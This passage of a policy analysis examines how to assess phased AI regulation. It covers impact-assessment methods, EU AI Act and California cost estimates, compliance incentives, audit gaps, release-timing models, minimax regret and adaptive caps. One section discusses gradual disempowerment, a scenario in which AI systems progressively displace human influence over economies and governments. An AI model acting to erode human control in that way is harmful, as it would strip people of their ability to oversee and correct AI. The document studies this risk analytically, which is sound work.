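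The European Commission's *Better Regulation Toolbox* (2023) makes a similar distinction. In the summary table for each impact assessment, officials list one-off and recurrent costs in separate columns.

US federal agencies use Circular A-4 to assess regulations. The Biden administration rewrote it in 2023, but the White House budget office brought back the 2003 version in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The 2003 text asks agencies to consider different compliance dates and gives reasons for and against delay. Delaying a fishing rule might let boats take so many breeding fish that they endanger the fishery. But an industry that needs a year to plan its production can comply much more cheaply if it gets that year. An executive order printed in the Federal Register (2025) also requires agencies to estimate the total costs or savings of each new or repealed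 rule, and a single total doesn't show when the costs occur.

| | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off and recurring costs | Early capital costs separate from running costs | Separate columns | A schedule showing when costs and benefits arise |
| Baseline | Business as usual | No change in policy, including expected trends | The world without the rule |
| Time horizon | 10 years for regulations | Chosen for each proposal | Long enough for all important effects |
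| Risk during adjustment | Costs of risks, with rare disasters considered "proportionately" | General guidance on assessing risk | Alternative compliance dates, and probabilities for the costliest rules |

The last row is the weakest because none of the three tells officials to add up the hazard between a rule's announcement and its full effect. The Green Book does warn that the usual ranges around an estimate often miss rare disasters, and it recommends decision trees for choices that are hard to reverse.

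### What two assessments of AI rules counted

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies many of its heaviest requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as software that employers use to choose among job applicants. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification could add €3,000–7,500, and users might spend €5,000–8,000 a year on human oversight.

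A supporting study led by the research institute CEPS put the cost of a new quality-management system at €193,000–330,000 initially and about €71,000 a year after that. A small company without one could therefore pay more to set one up than the average AI system is worth. The Commission's main estimates were for 2025, but the high-risk rules now start at the end of 2027. All of these figures measure the cost of compliance, not the harm systems might do before the rules apply.

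California's assessment covered the path in more detail. The state's privacy agency proposed rules requiring businesses to tell people when software makes significant decisions about them, and usually to let them opt out. The package also included cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the package would cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of $1.0 billion a year over ten years. It estimated that the automated-decision rules would cost $835 million in the first year and $125–250 million a year after that.

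Behnke and colleagues assumed that each later year of the automated-decision rules would cost 15–30% as much as the first, so the later figures are less certain than they look. They used a similar method for other parts of the package, and the package would eventually cost about $464 million a year. An end-state comparison would use that figure and leave out the first-year cost, which is more than seven times as large.

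Behnke and colleagues also modelled the state's economy from 2027 to 2036. They projected that in the first year, investment would be $31 billion below the baseline and there would be 98,000 fewer jobs. The California Department of Finance (2024) accepted most of the method, but asked why investment would start 5.5% lower and end almost 36% higher.

In 2025 the agency narrowed the rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that this halved the ten-year compliance cost. The table compares the original estimates, including those in the agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), with those in its final *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*.

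| | Original rules | Narrower rules |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost over ten years | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Jobs lost | 126,000 in 2030 | 92,000 in 2028 |
| Jobs gained | 241,000 in 2036 | 358,000 in 2037 |
| Cybercrime losses avoided, first year | $1.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Cybercrime losses avoided, last year | $66 billion in 2036 | $111 billion in 2037 |

The forecast recovery depends on the fall in cybercrime, the only benefit with a dollar value. In the final version, that benefit totals $282 billion over ten years, and 39% of it, $111 billion, comes in the last year, 2037. That is about fifty times the losses that Californians reported to the FBI in 2023. Many victims never report a loss, but the estimate still requires cybercrime to grow enormously.

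CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, published a critique objecting that the cost estimates omit how consumers and businesses would respond to the rules. Business groups have an interest in higher cost estimates, but the objection matters for a phased rule because companies have years to respond before they must comply.

California counted temporary losses of jobs and investment, but the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) found no reliable way to value the benefits to consumers. Without that value, nobody can calculate what consumers lose while they wait for protection, and the agency's final form does not include that loss.

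### What companies do before the deadline

The AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices. The new regulation took effect six days before the original deadline.

These dates also determine which systems the rules cover. A high-risk system on the market before the deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. Companies therefore have a reason to release early, much as chip buyers stock up before export controls.

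Suppose companies launch 100 high-risk systems a month, and people use each one for five years without a significant change. The table shows the share of systems in use that the rules cover, first if launches continue at the usual pace and then if companies rush out a year's launches just before the deadline.

| | Usual pace | A year's launches brought forward |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 0% | 0% |
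| December 2028 | 20% | 0% |
| December 2029 | 40% | 20% |
| December 2030 | 60% | 40% |
| December 2032 | 100% | 100% |

Many real systems change more often than this, so their exemptions would end sooner. But the exemption gives companies a reason to delay significant redesigns, including ones that would make a system safer.

A government can instead give older systems a later deadline. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, an unofficial copy of the amended law, general-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply by August 2, 2027. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030. If all older systems in the example had two years to comply, coverage would jump to 100% in December 2029, and a company could delay compliance by at most two years by rushing a launch.

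Companies may also delay complying. Suppose complying costs a company 100 if it starts early and 130 if it waits until the last few months. If the government might weaken the rule and cut the cost to 50, waiting is cheaper on average when the chance of that is above 37.5%.

Recent experience encourages companies to wait. California's agency noted in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) that public comments had asked it to remove some of the requirements it dropped. In Europe, the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, so companies spent more than eight months unsure whether the August deadline would hold. A company that waits can then lobby for more time by truthfully saying that it isn't ready.

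EU lawmakers justified the postponement by arguing that technical standards and the appointment of national authorities were running late, and that keeping the original date could significantly raise costs. This is a reasonable case for delay, since companies cannot easily meet standards that do not exist yet. It would be stronger if the lawmakers had also estimated the harm during the extra 16 months.

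Some companies may respond by moving, or by selling elsewhere first. The California agency expects its rules to divert some business to competitors in other states. A company cannot avoid the AI Act by moving its head office, because the Act also covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, but it can withhold a product from Europe. Withholding a faulty hiring tool protects Europeans from its faults, but they also lose any benefits it would have brought them. Withholding a product does much less to protect them from a catastrophe that starts elsewhere.

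### Could a compulsory wait make models worse?

Regulators can also make developers wait before each release. Qi (2026) argues in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* that this can backfire. In Qi's model, two firms build AI systems that become better and safer with more development time. The first to release gets 70% of the market in the main example, so each tries to release just before the other, and both release far too early.

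Suppose a regulator makes firms wait between announcing that a model is finished and releasing it. Qi concludes that firms then race to announce rather than to release. They release their models on the same date as before, but the models are worse because firms stopped work on them earlier. The table applies Qi's formulas, with time in years and quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Announcement | Release | Quality at release |
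|---|---|---|---|
| No compulsory wait | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Wait of 0.19, no changes allowed after the announcement | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Wait of 0.19, firms keep improving the model | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Minimum quality standard, set at the best level | 2.64 | 2.64 | 0.93 |

The result assumes that a model's quality is frozen at the announcement, as it might be if a regulator had to review a fixed version. Qi adds that competition must be intense, and that the advantage of being first must come from announcing the model rather than releasing it. If firms can instead keep working on the model during the wait before release, Qi finds that the wait improves quality. This holds only if firms cannot announce an unfinished model, since otherwise they would announce earlier and release on the old date.

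Even with frozen models, the conclusion does not follow from Qi's formulas. A wait that applies to both firms reduces the rewards for going first and second by the same proportion, so it should not change the timing of their announcements. Both would still announce at 0.38 and release the same models at 0.57.

The policy could still backfire if something else set the release date. For example, a firm that wanted to launch at the same time as a foreign rival exempt from the compulsory wait would have to finish its model 0.19 years earlier. An assessor should therefore check which rivals are exempt and whether developers may fix problems during the review.

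Qi prefers a minimum quality standard because firms cannot meet it by announcing early. But Qi notes that a standard nobody can define precisely may work like a delay, and the EU's missing technical standards show how easily that can happen.

### A year without audits

Frontier developers face staged rules in the United States too. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, so the baseline path already includes much of what New York requires.

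Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, but its annual independent audits of large frontier developers don't begin until 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). For a year, developers will have duties under the law but won't have to undergo independent audits.

How much that year matters depends on when the danger comes. Suppose good audits would cut the hazard by a fifth. If the hazard is 0.35% a month, as in the earlier example of two critical years, a year without audits adds about 0.008 to cumulative hazard, which is equivalent to losing about 0.8% of the value of the end state. If the same danger is spread evenly over 75 years, a year without audits adds only about 0.0002.

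Auditors could also use the year to prepare. Suppose auditors who start immediately, without agreed methods, cut the hazard by only 5%. If the hazard is 0.35% a month, they would reduce cumulative hazard by about 0.004 over two years. Auditors who spent the first year preparing and then cut the hazard by 20% would reduce it by about 0.008 in the second year alone. Starting immediately would be better only if more than three quarters of the hazard came in the first year.

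### A timetable for the assessor

The table below lists the main dates for the EU and US state rules. Alston & Bird (2025) give the California date for automated decisions, and Skadden's *California Finalizes CPPA Regulations* (2025) gives the audit dates. The third column is a forecast based on companies' incentives. For each uncovered risk, an assessor should estimate the monthly harm and how long the risk will stay uncovered, and count irreversible losses separately from recoverable ones. The assessor should also repeat the calculation with each date a year later, since governments may postpone the dates again.

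| Start date | Who is covered | What they are likely to do | Which risk is uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2, 2026, EU | Providers of older systems that generate images, sound, video or text, which must now mark their output | Add marks to current products | Unmarked material already in circulation |
| January 1, 2027, New York and Illinois | Large frontier developers | Publish safety promises that are easy to keep | Broken promises that no auditor has to look for, and smaller developers |
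| January 1, 2027, California | Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions | Involve a person, because the final rules exclude decisions with human involvement | Decisions in which that person rarely overrules the software |
| August 2, 2027, EU | Providers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 | Withdraw some old models instead of making them comply | Copies that people have already downloaded |
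| December 2, 2027, EU | Providers and users of new stand-alone high-risk systems | Sell a first unit before the deadline and avoid significant redesigns | Older designs, with no final deadline for most private users |
| 2028, Illinois | Large frontier developers, which now need independent audits | Look for a lenient auditor | Harm from models used or stolen before the first audit |
| April 1, 2028, 2029 and 2030, California | Businesses that need cybersecurity audits, starting with those that have more than $100 million in revenue | Put off security work if their deadline is late | Personal data held by smaller businesses |
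| August 2, 2028, EU | Makers of products with new high-risk AI built in | Launch before the deadline | Products of an older design |
| August 2, 2030, EU | Providers and public authorities with older high-risk systems | Replace systems late, or ask for more time | Harm to people who depend on public services until then |

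## Objections to judging by the path, and choosing when it cannot be forecast

A timetable of deadlines keeps an assessor's attention on the adjustment period, but the assessor can focus on that period too much. A policy can bring the world safely through every stage and still lead to a bad end state, and the assessor's forecasts of the paths may be little better than guesses.

### When the end state is the danger

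*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future without any sudden crisis. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need people's work, so a government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep them reasonably content.

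If AI does the work instead, governments and companies have less reason to keep people content. People also become less able to exert influence deliberately, since workers nobody needs cannot strike and have less to spend. Where an economy already rewards things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Losses in one area spread to others, for example when companies use their wealth to obtain laws that make them richer. Eventually people might be unable to command resources or influence events at all. For years before that, their living standards could keep rising while their share of influence shrank.

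*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between how much influence people have, on a scale of 0 to 1, and whether they could realistically regain what they have lost. The loss is permanent only if they could not. If people lost 3% of their remaining influence each year, they would lose less than 5% in 18 months but about 70% in 40 years. An assessor who counts only sudden catastrophes would put the hazard at zero throughout.

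The survival formula can include this danger if the assessor counts it in V, the value of the end state, as with a permanent hazard. Suppose policy A has a cumulative hazard of 0.02 and leads to an end state worth 100. Policy B lowers the hazard to 0.01 by letting AI run more of government and industry, but has a 30% chance of ending in permanent disempowerment, which would reduce the value of the end state to 20. B gives a better chance of survival (99.0% against 98.0%), but its end state is worth only 76 on average, so it scores about 75 overall, compared with 98 for A.

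People disagree about how likely such an ending is. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners, and if they did earn wages, governments could tax away more than half of those wages. The essay predicts that power will end up with a few people rather than with no people at all. It also argues that people could respond to a gradual problem as it emerged. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) points to how cheaply people were copying the Chinese model DeepSeek, and predicts that AI will be fairly decentralised, with many human owners.

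These replies depend on courts still protecting human owners and governments still answering to voters, and Kulveit and colleagues expect both to weaken. A tax on AI's income helps people only if they control the government that collects it. And if a few owners kept all the power, most people would still have lost theirs.

A better reason to doubt the scenario is that it includes so little opposition. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that its feedback only ever worsens the loss, although people who see their influence shrinking may organise against it. Such resistance would make a quiet loss of influence less likely but serious conflict along the way more likely.

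An assessor can watch for gradual loss by tracking measures that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, such as AI's share of the economy and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They regard direct limits on AI's influence as stopgaps.

### Temporary controls that last

A government might introduce a pause or an export ban for a dangerous period and never lift it. US export controls are a close precedent. The law authorizing them lapsed from 1994 to 2000 and again in 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act*, and presidents kept the licensing system running under emergency powers. The State Department's *Bush Executive Order Extending Technology Export Controls* (2001) describes the August 2001 order as lasting until Congress passed a new bill. Congress passed one in 2018, and the United States now uses the same licensing system to control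 AI chips.

An expiry date may not help much. A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it with a notice, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains. Jimmy Carter declared one in November 1979 over the hostages in Iran. Iran freed them in January 1981, yet every later president has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025). The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists a renewal in November 2025, 46 years after the declaration. The Trump administration (2026) also extended a separate Iran emergency declared in 1995.

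These cases show that temporary measures can last for decades, but not how often they do. Some temporary measures end quickly, such as the three-month halt on Nvidia's H20 sales.

An assessor can include persistence in the calculation. Suppose a control is meant to last two years, after which the government renews it each year with a fixed probability. If that probability is 50%, the control lasts three years on average. At 80% it lasts six years, and at 95% it lasts 21. The assessor should count the costs over the expected duration and treat a permanent control as one of several possible end states. Requiring the legislature to vote on each renewal would make persistence less likely, though it could also end a useful control at a dangerous moment.

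### Detailed forecasts and rough ones

Paths are usually harder to forecast than end states, as Jevons pointed out with his pendulum. A scenario of ten steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened, has only an 11% chance of happening as written.

Detail can nevertheless make a scenario more convincing. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

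Forecasts can also change what people do. Jedlička gives the example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. A widely read scenario of an AI race could similarly encourage governments to race, or to negotiate.

Comparing end states does not avoid these problems if events along the way can change the end state. But an assessor rarely needs a full scenario. In the earlier example, dropping a testing rule was worthwhile only if it added less than 0.049 to cumulative hazard, so the assessor has to judge whether the added hazard is below that threshold, not what will happen each month. The assessor can compare several rough paths and needs to investigate the assumptions that differ between them only if the paths give different answers.

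### How long adjustment might take

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but its effects to come only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention.

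If they are right, the adjustment period could last 20 years instead of 18 months. The table applies the survival formula to both periods, with the same hazard of 0.1% a month and a discount rate of 3% a year.

| | 18 months | 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative hazard | 0.018 | 0.24 |
| Chance of reaching the end state | 98.2% | 78.7% |
| Value today of 100 at the end state, if the world reaches it | 95.6 | 54.9 |

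Slow adjustment therefore makes the path more important, but not necessarily more dangerous, because the monthly hazard may be much lower when change is slow. The 20 years would be as safe as the 18 months in the table if the hazard were 0.0075% a month. People would also have longer to notice and correct mistakes.

Slow adjustment does not delay every harm, because a criminal can misuse a stolen model on the day of the theft. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is one reason they want society to build resilience rather than rely on restricting access. An assessor should estimate a separate adjustment period for each kind of harm.

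### A bias towards delay

Someone who studies the dangers of change will nearly always find a reason to wait. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can provide valuable time, but warn that preserving the status quo can become a goal in itself. As an example, they cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) think, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments" was premature, since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. This is a fair description of what happened, but weaker evidence about the risk at the time. Even if the chance of disaster had been 10%, by far the most likely outcome would have been no disaster.

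Assessing the path does not in itself favour delay. In the earlier example with state and step risk, the slower schedule was more dangerous unless researchers could halve both risks in under about eight months. An assessment becomes biased towards delay when it counts the danger of going ahead but leaves out the danger and losses from waiting.

The assessor also has to judge when a delay should end. Like the one-year pause assessed earlier, each year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least about 0.03. Suppose the hazard ahead is 0.10 and each year of safety research halves it. The first year lowers the hazard by 0.05, which justifies the delay, but the second lowers it by only 0.025, which does not. A government that assumed every year would help as much as the first would keep waiting, and after ten years it would have lost 26% of the end state's value to discounting.

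### Choosing by the largest regret

Some measures look sensible whether AI's effects arrive quickly or slowly. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) lists several that both camps can accept, including independent audits, transparency rules for developers, and a ban on AI controlling critical systems by itself. An assessor can begin with those, but whether many other policies are sensible depends on the speed of adjustment.

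Minimax regret is one way to choose a policy without knowing the probabilities. A policy's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best available policy would have in the same circumstances. The assessor finds each policy's largest possible regret, then picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose a developer can release a powerful model to everyone at once or in stages, and nobody knows whether software companies will adjust quickly or slowly. The values in this example are invented.

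| | Value if adjustment is fast | Value if adjustment is slow | Regret if fast | Regret if slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 100 | 60 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Staged release | 90 | 85 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The staged release is the better choice under minimax regret. Someone willing to use probabilities would also choose it if they put the chance of slow adjustment above 10/35, or about 29%.

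The rule does not always favour caution. If a general release were worth 80 under slow adjustment, its largest regret would be 5, and the rule would favour it. Someone who compared only the worst outcomes would still prefer the staged release, because its worst outcome is worth 85 and the general release's would be worth 80.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody should choose can change the result. Suppose the table also included a release without safeguards, worth 120 if adjustment is fast and 30 if it is slow. The largest regret would then be 25 for a general release, 30 for a staged one and 55 for the new option, so a general release would win. The rule also ignores how likely each scenario is, so one far-fetched catastrophe can determine the choice. An assessor should remove unserious options first, then check how probable a scenario would have to be before it should settle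 the choice.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo study a policy that adapts as people learn about a technology. In their model, people learn both by waiting and by using the technology, and wider use cannot be reversed. A firm decides how fast to expand use, but it may gain more than society does if the technology is good, or suffer less if it is bad.

The regulator caps the scale of the technology in each period and moves the cap as evidence comes in. The firm may stay below the cap without penalty. In a simple example, a technology has a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad. Each unit in use gives society a benefit of 10 a year if the technology is good and a harm of 15 a year if it is bad. The firm gets the full benefit but bears only a third of the harm. At most two units can be used, and using at least one for a year reveals whether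 the technology is good or bad. The table shows the expected totals over two years.

| Units in the first year | Value to society | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 11 |
| 1 | 12 | 18 |
| 2 | 10 | 22 |

The firm would start with two units, so the best cap is one. After a year, the regulator raises it to two if the technology is good and leaves it at one if it is bad.

The firm might also know something the regulator doesn't. If it had private evidence that the technology was bad, it would lose money by expanding, so it would stay below the cap voluntarily. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best cap is the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself. Within their model, this cap gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm's private knowledge and appetite for risk. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this cap is also the only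 policy with that guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reaches a related result for a fixed tax combined with a quota that moves as the regulator learns.

The proof supports a type of policy, but Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. The model has one firm, so it leaves out foreign rivals and races. It also assumes that whatever harms society harms the firm at least a little. This assumption is reasonable for a disaster that would kill everyone, but not for a product that makes money by deceiving its users.

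### Triggers and rehearsals

A government can approximate such a limit by writing triggers into law. For example, a cap on training compute could rise when independent evaluators confirm that certain safeguards work, and fall if someone steals a model's weights. Triggers help with two of the earlier objections because they show what evidence would end a control and make it harder to extend a delay out of habit.

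Triggers work only if the response comes faster than the danger grows. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes this criticism of Amodei's proposal to start with transparency laws and use what they reveal to design stricter rules. Amodei expected powerful AI in one or two years, and governments move slowly. In Gan's example of an 18-month path, the monthly hazard doubles every two and a quarter months on average. If collecting evidence takes two months and passing a new law takes another six, the hazard is about twelve times as high by the time the law applies. If the law already contains the trigger, the only delay is the two months spent collecting evidence, and the hazard has not quite doubled.

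Companies will also adapt to a trigger. Paz (2025) warns in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that firms learn to design products around regulatory categories without making the products safer. For instance, a rule that tightens after every reported incident gives companies a reason to report fewer incidents.

Paz recommends simulating a policy before adopting it, mainly to discover how people might respond rather than to predict what will happen. Paz has computer models in mind, but governments can also look for unexpected responses in a tabletop exercise, where people play the government, the developers and foreign rivals, and react to events that a referee announces. An exercise about a pause could reveal that the team playing a lab rushes its training runs before the start date, or that no official has the authority to inspect a data centre. In 2019, months before Covid-19, the US health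 department ran an influenza pandemic exercise called Crimson Contagion, which exposed confusion over which federal agency was in charge.

Exercises provide very little evidence about probabilities, because the players know that the stakes are not real and the referee chooses the events. Even if each run were a fair sample of the future, ten runs without a catastrophe would be compatible with a one-in-four chance of catastrophe in each.

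### A benchmark for side effects

*Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions* (Shu, 2026) tests whether structured methods can spot the side effects of a policy before it starts. The benchmark has 96 public-policy cases from eight fields, including energy, housing and finance. Each case has scores for the policy's direct benefit and for features such as the risk that companies will game it, how hard it is to reverse, and whether officials can carry it out. A method must identify the likely side effects and choose one of four actions. The last column gives possible AI examples, which are not from the benchmark.

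| Action | When it fits | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Implement | Strong benefit, few side effects, capable officials | Reporting of serious incidents |
| Modify | Sound idea that needs safeguards, better targeting or an end date | A compute cap with no expiry date |
| Pilot | Large possible benefit, but uncertain or hard to reverse | Wider access to a model that can find security flaws |
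| Block | Side effects outweigh the benefit | A pause announced a year ahead that nobody can verify |

Shu's simulator treats a policy as something that changes the system around it, and works out the action from the scores. It identified 97.5% of the side effects in the answer key, compared with 51% for a conventional cost-benefit method, which takes people's behaviour as fixed. But the simulator chose the exact action in only 87.5% of cases, while a method that traces chains of cause and effect did so in 94.8%.

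A method can find nearly every side effect more easily if it warns about everything. In a separate check of the most important risks in each case, the simulator flagged all seven types in every case, and only 42% of its warnings matched the important ones. When Shu limited it to two warnings per case, 79% matched, but it missed about a quarter of the important risks.

The benchmark is an aid to review, and Shu does not claim that it identifies causes. The simulator starts with risk scores someone has already assigned, so its results do not show that it could find those risks on its own. No independent experts checked the answers, and nobody has tested whether officials make better decisions with it. It is most useful for finding a side effect an assessor has overlooked. Shu also warns against treating all uncertainty as a reason to block a policy, since that would rule out policies a government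 could safely try on a small scale.
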